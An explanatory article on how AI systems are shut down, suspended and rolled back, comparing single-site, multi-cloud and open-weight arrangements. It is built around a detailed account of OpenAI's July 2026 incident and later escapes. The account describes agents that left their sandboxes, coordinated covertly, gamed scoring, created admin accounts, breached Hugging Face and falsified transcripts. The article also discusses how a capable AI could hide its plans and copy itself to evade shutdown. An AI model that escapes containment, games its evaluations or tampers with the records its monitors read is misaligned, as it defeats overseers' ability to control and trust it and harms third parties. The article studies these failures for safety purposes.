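# Shutting down and rolling back AI: one controlled system compared with many dispersed copies

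## What shutdown and rollback mean for an AI system

Shutting down an AI system means ending every running copy of it and keeping those copies from starting again. Rolling it back means replacing it with an earlier version. Developers need both because some faults appear only after release. Tests before release cover a small part of what users will try, and outsiders keep finding ways to make a model do more than it could when the tests ended. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, gave its model GPT-4o a new personality. Within days users reported that the model gave empty flattery, agreed with plainly false statements, and abandoned correct answers under slight pressure. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving models, reports that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

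Public debate mostly uses a different term, *kill switch*. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines it as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event in progress. The paper gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt the process when conditions become hazardous. The analogy is useful but limited, because a refinery is in one place and its operator knows where the valves are, while an AI model is software that can be copied at almost no cost and may run in many buildings under many owners at once. USA Today uses the term more loosely, for any guardrail that could keep an AI system from unwanted action, from cutting the power to a server to studying a model well enough to predict what it will do. How hard an AI system is to stop depends on what has to stop and who controls it.

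### What there is to stop

A model such as GPT-4o is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer sets by training. An *instance* is one copy of the model running on suitable chips, and a popular service runs many instances from identical weights. The operator (whoever controls the machines or accounts on which an instance runs) has to end instances and erase the file separately. When the operator ends an instance, the file stays on disk and can be used to start another. If the operator only erases the file, the instances already running continue, because each holds its own copy of the weights in its chips' memory.

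Most of the worry is about *agents*. An agent is a model joined to software, called a *harness*, that lets it take actions over many steps, such as searching a database, writing code or sending email. The harness supplies memory, tools and instructions, and sends the model a new request at each step. In an interview with USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the harness to a stage and script, and the model to an actor, who may have an understudy. Nguyen said that if he loses his connection to OpenAI, he can switch to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then to a model on Amazon's or Google's cloud, then to a Chinese one. A harness may take only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, often on several machines. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops.

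That conclusion applies when nobody knows where the harness is running. If it runs on servers that a known business pays for, the business can switch it off. Nguyen also goes too far in claiming that a model without its harness has no personality and so cannot be rogue. *M-CARE* attributes GPT-4o's flattery to the training of the model itself, which gave too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction, and not to the standard ChatGPT shell around it. A fault may lie in the weights or in the harness, and stopping the wrong one leaves the fault in place.

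OpenAI's emergency system can stop a model's output without stopping the code that requests it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, which the company has installed across its research computers. Every research job registers and receives an identifying number. Each time the job requests model output, the engine that runs the model on the chips checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring program revokes that permission, the engine refuses the job's requests and output ends. The job's own code, or harness, keeps running and may keep sending requests, but it can do little unless it has another model to call or a scheduled action left to carry out.

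An AI system's actions can also keep having effects after it is shut down, as when it has sent an email, made a payment or written faulty code that another program has since installed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. They grant that disconnecting a model on known infrastructure is often practical and effective. Disconnection achieves less once other people and programs have acted on the model's output, because the process may no longer need the model.

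### The terms, in one example

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers' questions. The retailer wrote the harness, which can look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The model belongs to a developer, and the harness reaches it over the internet through the developer's programming interface, or API. A customer reports that the agent has sent her a stranger's address and order history.

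The quickest response is *suspension*, which blocks use of the model but leaves its weights in place so that service can resume. The retailer can cancel the key its harness uses to call the model, or the developer can block the retailer's account. A suspension can also be much narrower. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

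*Shutdown* goes further, since it ends all running instances and prevents their restart. The term is unclear unless it specifies what is being shut down. The retailer can shut down its agent but not the model, which the developer's other customers are also using.

*Rollback* replaces the current version of the harness or the model with an earlier one. If the leak began when the retailer rewrote the agent's instructions last week, the retailer can restore the old instructions. If it began when the developer released a new model, the harness can call the previous one, as long as the developer still offers it. OpenAI retires old models after giving notice by email and on a public page, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use. A customer who finds a fault in the new model after the old one has been retired cannot return to the old one. Rollback also doesn't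 help if the earlier version has the same fault, unnoticed until now.

*Recall* means getting back or disabling copies that have left the developer's hands. The retailer rents its model, so there is nothing to recall. If the developer had supplied the weights for the retailer to run on its own servers, it would have to persuade or compel the retailer to delete them, or have built in a way to disable them remotely. Recall applies only to copies of the model. Asking the customer to delete the stranger's address is a repair of effects, which is a separate task that switching off the model cannot accomplish.

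A *fallback* is the weaker or older system that takes over in the meantime, such as a previous model, an ordinary program with a fixed menu, or staff on the telephone. A retailer that let its telephone staff go when it deployed the agent can still stop the agent, but has a strong reason to leave it running.

*Deletion of weights* destroys the file that holds them. It is permanent only if every copy is deleted, and a system can be shut down without it. Deletion also destroys good evidence, because investigators can no longer run the model to reproduce the leak.

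### A graduated list of responses

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They took the routines with which security teams handle computer intrusions and fitted them to advanced models already in use. A deployment correction, in their sense, is a restriction that a developer places on a released model in response to danger. They sort these into five groups:

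1. Restrictions on users, such as blocking particular people or admitting only those on an approved list.
2. Limits on frequency, such as a cap on the number of requests a model accepts in an hour.
3. Restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering dangerous output, shortening the text that the model can take into account at once, or limiting how far it can act on its own.
4. Restrictions on use, such as barring high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from outside tools.
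5. Shutdown.

The retailer's leak would probably call for a response from the middle of the list, such as filtering addresses out of outgoing messages or removing the model's access to order records. O'Brien and colleagues group four rather different acts under shutdown. A developer may pull the model from the market, cut the power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, decommission it (which can include destroying data and machines), or bar its return until independent reviewers approve. Although all four count as shutdown, pulling a model from the market while keeping its weights is strictly a suspension, since the developer can bring it back, whereas decommissioning may be final.

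O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containment, which keeps harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, disabling their account is containment, while changing the model so that it no longer gives such help is remediation. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but remediation still matters because the next user could otherwise get the same help.

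One invented case covers the whole sequence. At one in the morning, about 15 per cent of a new model's answers stop matching the questions, and the share climbs to about 30 per cent over the next hour. A user has set one instance to work on a universal antiviral drug, and it has broken into the stream of requests to other instances to use their computing power. An automatic safeguard, triggered when 3 per cent of answers are unsatisfactory, cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security staff have concluded from the remaining traffic that someone is tampering with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and orders an emergency shutdown. The company then declines to restore any earlier model until it knows whether those models can also tamper with requests.

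The company in this example runs every instance and sees all the traffic, which makes shutdown and rollback much easier. O'Brien and colleagues write that their restrictions suit models behind an interface that the developer or a partner controls. They consider these restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models.

The phrase "deployment corrections" spread slowly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopted it along with the diagram of the process, but it cites *Deployment Corrections* as "our report", so the same group was reusing its own term. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is stronger evidence that the phrase has spread, because it calls for regulators to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Under the bill, a company that receives a stop order must also preserve the weights.

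The idea of graded steps is common in other sources, though the phrase itself is not. *Beyond Training* defines an off-switch as the ability to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a version or terminate the whole platform. It says four vendors have part of this ability, including Anthropic, whose usage policy moves from throttling to suspension to termination. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches the response to the severity of the incident, up to shutting down networks and denying computing power. The milder steps have more precedent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that companies have already revoked or restricted access to models over comparatively minor incidents.

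How well companies have prepared for a serious incident is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's statement about its preparations, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduces, mentions formal plans, thresholds for escalation and staff on call. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic promises in its policy to develop procedures, including pausing training and restricting access, but gives little detail on what it would do after a security breach. By mid-2026, specialists were still asking for basic tools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists automatic rollback to "known-safe checkpoints" (saved earlier states of a model) among the tools that could be developed, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that the large developers founded, says the field is in the early stages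 of building ways to handle incidents.

### Five measures of a stop

One stop can be compared with another on five measures: time to stop, completeness, persistence, reversibility of effects, and disruption to those who depend on the system.

*Time to stop* runs from the first sign of trouble to the end of the last instance. Carrying out the order can be quick. Control Room takes at most 35 seconds, according to ETV Bharat. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which the system needs to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. Deciding takes longer. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive an alarm have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and they must pause the activity if they cannot. Noticing the problem may take longest. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its present monitoring would have alerted its security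 team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Axios reports. An automatic limit can shorten the wait because it can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

*Completeness* is the share of running instances that the stop ends. If N instances are running when the order goes out and n of them end, completeness is n/N. A company with a full inventory of its machines knows N, but without one, completeness is unknown however large n is. Even high completeness can mislead, since the one remaining instance may be the one doing the damage.

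*Persistence* is whether the system stays stopped. Large data centres have backup systems to save their workloads in an outage (The Indian Express, 2026), and these may bring a model back after someone cuts the power. By contrast, OpenAI built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room itself fails. People can also undo a stop by issuing a new key or loading a saved copy of the weights. The moratorium in *Deployment Corrections* is meant to prevent that.

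*Reversibility of effects* is the degree to which people can undo what the system has already done. The retailer can recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot make a customer forget an address the system revealed. Stopping the system quickly helps only by reducing how much there is to undo.

*Harm to those who depend on the system* often determines whether anyone shuts it down. O'Brien and colleagues expect shutdown to break customers' applications more often than narrower restrictions do, and to risk lives in certain industries. They cite two early withdrawals that caused little disruption. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on either. Microsoft withdrew Tay because of toxic output, which seems to conflict with the claim in *M-CARE* that the GPT-4o rollback was the first documented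 emergency intervention of its kind. A broad shutdown also affects people who don't use the system. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops everything else running there and exposes the company to liability and angry customers.

Shutdown methods that do better on one measure tend to do worse on another. Cutting the power to a building quickly stops everything running inside, but it also harms bystanders. Cancelling the retailer's key affects only the retailer and its customers, but it leaves the same fault in any other firm's agent that calls the same model.

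### Three arrangements

A system's results on these measures depend heavily on where it runs. Three idealized arrangements cover the range, though few real systems match any of them exactly. They differ mainly in their *control points*, the people, accounts, machines or companies through which someone can stop instances. Feldgoise and colleagues use a similar term, "intervention owner", for whoever has technical control of a switch, and they warn that this may not be the technology's developer or owner. Anyone who wants a system stopped therefore needs to find out where the trouble originates and who holds the least disruptive switch that would end it.

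In a *single-site system*, the weights and all the instances are at one location under one operator. Vermeer told USA Today that stopping AI on the scale of a building "could be trivially easy", by pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access. Leading models are rarely confined to a single site. Axios and The Indian Express both stress that strong AI systems run across many machines, and The Indian Express adds that the data centres are scattered across the globe. The nearest real examples of single-site systems are a model still being tested inside its developer's own facilities, if those are all in one place, and a small model that a hospital or factory has trained itself and keeps on its own server. A public model downloaded to a firm's server room doesn't qualify, because the same weights exist elsewhere.

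A *multi-cloud service* is a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not publish, that customers can use through the developer's own platform and several cloud companies. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, was one. Each cloud adds a company with its own machines, customers and routines. *Beyond Training* notes, for example, that Amazon's Bedrock service has its own procedure for retiring models. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep track of who has full access to a model, who hosts it, and who only sends it requests. Without that record, a developer cannot know whether its stop order has reached everyone.

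An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The developer can remove the file from its own website but cannot shut down copies that others have already downloaded. Each holder is a control point only for its own instances.

Many systems fall between these two arrangements. A developer may license its weights to a few large customers and rent the model to everyone else. A model with public weights may still get much of its traffic through a handful of hosting companies that can be identified and contacted. A system can also move from one arrangement to the other. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose best model leaks and becomes effectively open. An agent can combine both arrangements if its harness sometimes calls a closed model and sometimes a downloaded one.

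| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the instances | Control points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site system | The operator | The operator, at one location | One operator, who may have several switches |
| Multi-cloud service | The developer, with copies on the clouds that host the model | The developer and each cloud company | Several, all known by name |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who has downloaded them | Anyone with suitable chips | As many as there are operators, a number nobody knows |

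## Shutting down a system run by one operator at one site

The argument that a single-site system can simply be switched off has five premises:

1. The operator knows where the system is running.
2. The operator controls the power, the network and the accounts there.
3. No copy of the model exists anywhere else.
4. Someone notices the fault before the damage is done.
5. Someone with the authority to stop the system decides to stop it.

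If all five are true, little can go wrong. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building could be trivially easy, which assumes an operator who knows the building and controls it. Under that assumption he is right, because pulling a plug takes no skill once a person is standing next to it, knows it is the right plug and has permission to pull it. Most of the work is getting someone into that position, and OpenAI was slow to do so in July 2026, in the best-documented case so far.

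### Location, control and copies

If a hospital trains a small model and keeps it on its own server, its technicians know where the model is, have the passwords, and can disconnect the server. Copies are still a weak point. The nightly backup contains the weights, and so may the laptop on which a contractor tested the model before installing it. These copies do nothing while stored, but someone who doesn't know about the fault that led to the shutdown could start one later.

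A large developer knows which data centres it uses but may not know every job that runs in them. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from late 2023, describes a hypothetical engineer who discovers that GPT-4 is preparing to copy itself across the internet. The engineer has to turn off ChatGPT, several programming interfaces served from data centres around the world, and any experiments colleagues are running, which may not be listed anywhere. Even when one company has full control of a system, a shutdown may not last. The essay cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 and accidentally put back online during a test about a week later.

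An operator can also lose control of its accounts while its machines remain physically secure. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters (groups of networked machines that software manages as one), and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI still controlled the machines and the network, so it could regain control of the accounts. But an agent with administrator rights could in principle start new instances or interfere with an order to stop. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI advises other organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment. An operator therefore needs at least one shutdown switch that no account inside the cluster can reach.

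*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, raises a more basic objection to the premise about copies. It argues that a system smarter than its operators would hide its plans until it could run somewhere else, perhaps in a rogue state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Shutting down the original would therefore achieve nothing by the time anyone saw a reason to do it.

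The July agents match only part of that picture. They got onto other companies' machines and tried to conceal what they had done, but their deception was aimed at a better test score, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. They described much of what they were doing openly in their written reasoning. The behavior of such careless agents is weak evidence of how a careful one would behave, so the objection still applies to the more capable systems it concerns. With the models of 2026, the problem was that people failed to act on what they could already see.

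### What each stop leaves running

The mildest stop is to end a single job, such as one test run. Other jobs keep running, including those that use the same weights, and any files or accounts the job created remain. This limitation matters more when agents cooperate. In July, agents on separate tasks left one another notes and took up each other's unfinished work, so if one agent's job had been ended, the others could have continued its project.

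Revoking credentials (the passwords and keys that let a program use other systems) leaves the model running but reduces what it can reach. This works only if the operator revokes every credential the agents hold and the agents cannot get new ones. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on July 5, but by July 13 agents again had administrator access to the same internal service.

Cutting the network goes further by disconnecting instances from the outside world, though they keep computing and those on the same internal network may still be able to reach one another. The operator may also lose its own remote access. At OpenAI, a fault once removed every network route from a group of machines with GPUs, the chips that run its models. Engineers had to reinstall the machines' software on a large scale, and recovery took longer because they had no emergency tool for restoring the connection. An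 operator that relies on a network cut should prepare a way to restore the connection beforehand, since fear of a long outage is a reason to delay the cut.

Cutting off a system's network access also rarely removes every connection. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI reduced the outside connections of its training systems after July but kept some for measurement, logging and checking users' identities. It then had its own agents attack the remaining services, and they found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave the agents limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions.

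Stopping a whole cluster ends every job on it, including harmless research. It doesn't undo any tampering with the machines, which is why OpenAI rebuilt its compromised cluster before using it again. Cutting the power ends every instance in the building at once and clears the chips' memory, but it also stops the monitoring and may destroy evidence held only in that memory. If the operator rents its machines, someone else controls the power.

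The stored weights survive all of these stops, so keeping a model stopped takes a separate step, which OpenAI calls quarantine. The company moved the saved versions of its research model into restricted storage, removed the available copies from the places where researchers had kept them, and began changing the keys that protect them. The stops also do not reach other people's machines. The July agents had programs running on Hugging Face's servers and in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. If someone had cut OpenAI's power, the agents directing those programs would have stopped, but the programs and the stolen passwords would have remained.

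### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The incident began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They got onto the internet, looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and eventually got into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

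All of this ran on one operator's research infrastructure, the closest example in the public record to a single-site system. The infrastructure included several clusters and rented cloud services and was not all in one building. The case is therefore a fair test of whether a single operator notices a problem and decides what to do, but a weaker test of whether having the system in one location helps.

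Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents. They focused on activity from July 7 to July 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the datasets missed a small part of the activity, and there was so much data that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

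To stop a system, someone has to notice the first sign of trouble, understand it, decide to act, carry out the decision, and then check that nothing is left. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | First message, unnoticed |
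| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Sign received |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that stopping the run is not required | Decision to continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff open a security incident, take the affected service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | Partial stop |
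| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume on a rebuilt service | Restart |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | Fault returns |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Harm to outsiders |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | Sign from outside |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI leads staff to begin stopping ExploitGym runs | Alert and stop |
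| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the evaluation completely | Cause understood |
| July 23 | Staff report all work with the research model's family shut down and its weights locked | Stop reported complete |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it | Wider stop |
| July 29 | Staff find and shut down one more saved version, which had seen little traffic | Correction after checking |

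The June 27 entry shows that responders had identified the right evaluation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They also knew that agents were using the service both to communicate and to get into the network. They could have stopped the evaluation at that point and lost only a test run. OpenAI had detected the problem but misjudged its importance.

Staff made a similar misjudgement on July 5, when they found a compromised service and repaired it as they might have after an ordinary intrusion. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, because the people leading the response did not yet know that the board existed or what it meant. Two days later, the model that had caused the trouble was back in the same kind of test, and it got out again in about a day.

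OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was under way. METR reports that activity wound down after a large number of agents' runs ended early on July 12, but could not establish why so many ended then. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days later, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. The July 19 alert concerned different actions, directed at OpenAI's own machines. Responders linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later, when credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

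Once staff decided to act, they moved quickly. In the first hours of July 20, they removed the unauthorised accounts, closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and cut off outbound network access. The July 23 report put completeness, measured as n/N, at one, but N was wrong because someone had overlooked a saved version that few people used. Although the operator had built and trained every version itself, it needed ten days from the alert to find the last one.

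Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. But the dates reflect poorly on OpenAI, and a company trying to make itself look better would have had good reason to leave out the advice of June 27.

### The changed procedure and its first test

OpenAI's revised procedure relies on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which an automated monitor examines the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in July. In August it made them compulsory for all reinforcement learning (RL, or training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was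 the released model that took a smaller part in the attack.

The monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity is detected. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false or pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection.

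The new rule changes what happens when people are unsure. On June 27, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. If that alert had counted as severe under the new rule, they would have had to show that it was false to continue the run, which they could not have done because it was accurate.

OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Given what happened on July 7, the authority to restart deserves as much attention as the authority to stop. Staff now restore work case by case, subject to review. OpenAI is also developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task, so that responders don't have to find them one at a time.

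OpenAI's stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. As a step towards it, the company is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the people it pages do not answer. The main reason is speed. The July agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, much of it over a weekend. Vermeer told USA Today that anyone using a kill switch wants to use it quickly but also wants to be fairly sure that it is necessary. Stopping a system without waiting for a person is faster but leads to more false alarms. That trade-off may be acceptable for a test run but not for a service that a hospital depends on.

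On September 20, an internal OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post when it reached a chatbot on the public internet, which its task did not permit. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, gives the times from OpenAI's report. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended about two and a half hours after that. Staff had expected an automatic stop, but it did not happen, and confusion followed.

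Detection had improved greatly since May, when a sign that staff had seen led to nothing for weeks. The delay now came between understanding the problem and ending the run, which should be easy when one company owns the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described this in its headline as a failed kill switch. The automatic stop did fail, but staff eventually ended the run. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) discussed the delay alongside US lawmakers' efforts to require such switches. A law requiring a company to have a switch would not by itself have shortened the delay. Second Thoughts recommends rehearsing a shutdown before anyone needs it, and a drill is a simple way to discover that an automatic stop does not work.

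The investigation also found faults in the monitoring. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, agents had reached outside services by similar means at other times, and the monitors had rated some of those cases too low in severity. In some, the agent failed to get the information it was looking for, and this was taken as a sign that it had never reached the outside service. Such a mistake is dangerous under any rule that applies its strict deadline only to severe alerts.

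Mediafax also reports a case that took much longer to detect. On June 18 an OpenAI agent that was looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 during a review of past activity, after the run had ended, and told the Australian government on September 10. Australian authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI has also notified dozens of other organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects, and it expects its review to last months. In mid-September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six more cases and a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

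OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the set-up. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models then read the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can go through a full record to decide whether a person should step in. The result is encouraging, but the test took place under favorable conditions, because OpenAI had studied this incident for months and used hindsight from it to improve its monitoring. The September run is better evidence of how the monitoring handles something new, and there the system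 was fast in one case and too lenient in others.

Monitors also need accurate records. METR judged that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true if they describe different records. Either way, agents were experimenting with the evidence that an operator would use to decide whether to stop them.

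Since October OpenAI has tried to limit the damage if a system is stopped late. It resumed training on October 1 and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can practise browsing. If a monitor is slow or an automatic stop fails, the agent should be able to reach fewer outside systems. This makes a research system somewhat more like the isolated site assumed in the simple argument, though Exame notes that the infrastructure is not physically disconnected and that OpenAI expects future models may find other gaps. By November OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that monitoring now covers every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

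### Whether a company would stop a profitable system

Even a company that sees the danger in time may prefer to keep the system running. If Anyone Builds It says that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams, and that developers who found models planning to steal their own weights explained each case away. According to Second Thoughts, the people harmed by a shutdown, such as employees with shares and customers with deadlines, know who they are and will complain, while everyone else is spared some unknown chance of some unknown disaster and will never know it. Each delay seems reasonable because another day of analysis might settle the matter, but the delays add up until the decision is rushed. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and postponing the launch would have left no proof that the warnings were right.

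Vermeer's version turns on liability. He told USA Today that if the people who hold the switch don't have to pay for damage when they fail to use it, using it may not be rational for them. A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the total harm if it is real and the system keeps running, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile for society when

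p × H > C.

A company that would pay only a share s of the harm, and that cares only about its own accounts, stops when

p × s × H > C.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of harm worth $10 billion, and stopping costs the company $50 million. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the cost of stopping. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, which is less than the cost of stopping, so it keeps the system running. These numbers are invented, and the probability of harm is not known when a real alarm is raised, but the gap between the two conditions is real and grows as s, the company's share of the damage, falls towards zero.

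The training pauses of August and September 2026 are the best evidence against the strong form of this claim. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had spent two weeks without RL training on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. A second pause, after the escape of September 20, lasted 11 days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the improvements made after July had proved insufficient. OpenAI will not resume training the model from the September incident and planned to start a new run instead. In November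 it said that it was also holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI gave up time in a competitive market to do this and says that the August work significantly set back its research, so it is sometimes willing to stop valuable work. Still, the August pause was narrow. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that it covered one kind of training plus the large run, while smaller experiments went on. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of research projects on hacking and on the coming model, Astra, also stayed on hold until they met a stricter security standard. None of this took a product away from paying customers, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had not affected the availability of its products.

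The reasons for the August pause also complicate the evidence. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had separately concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, had already committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and the risk finding as grounds for the change. A pause that a company has promised in writing is easier to carry out than one it has to argue for during a crisis, and Second Thoughts recommends setting clear criteria in advance. The reasons for the September pause are less settled. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it in its headline with agents that had probed government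 websites, whereas TechSpot says that OpenAI's own report links it to the escape.

Both pauses came after harm to outsiders had become public. By then s had risen, since further incidents would have driven away customers, tried regulators' patience and perhaps led to lawsuits. The pauses are therefore consistent with both the arithmetic above and genuine caution, and they are not evidence of what OpenAI would do about a private warning about a product that earns money. The GPT-4o withdrawal of 2025 is also weak evidence, because OpenAI could give users the previous version and keep their subscriptions.

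Reluctance to lose revenue also does not explain much of the July incident, because the research model had no customers. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have lost only some research time, so C was small, yet the responders let it run. They had underestimated p or H, probably both, because nobody had yet seen agents behave this way on such a scale. Making companies liable for the damage would reduce their incentive to ignore an alarm, but the people on call on June 27 did not recognise what was happening.

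## Withdrawing a model that runs on several companies' clouds

OpenAI owned every job it had to stop in July 2026. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic, over its objections, to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release. Customers could also get the model from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Within about four hours, Anthropic and Amazon had announced that the model was off. Several companies can evidently stop one model quickly if they all cooperate, but in June they could not turn it off for only some people.

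### Who runs the model on each route

Even within one cloud, customers may reach a closed model by more than one route. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Bedrock is AWS's own service for using models from various developers, while Claude Platform on AWS gives customers Anthropic's platform and bills them through AWS. AI Radar (2026), a guide to AWS's AI products, recommends Claude Platform on AWS over Bedrock to customers who need new Claude features on the day they appear, so the two services do not always change at the same time. Channy (2026), on AWS's news blog, also listed different locations for them: Northern Virginia and Stockholm for Bedrock, and the Americas, Europe and Asia Pacific for Claude Platform on AWS.

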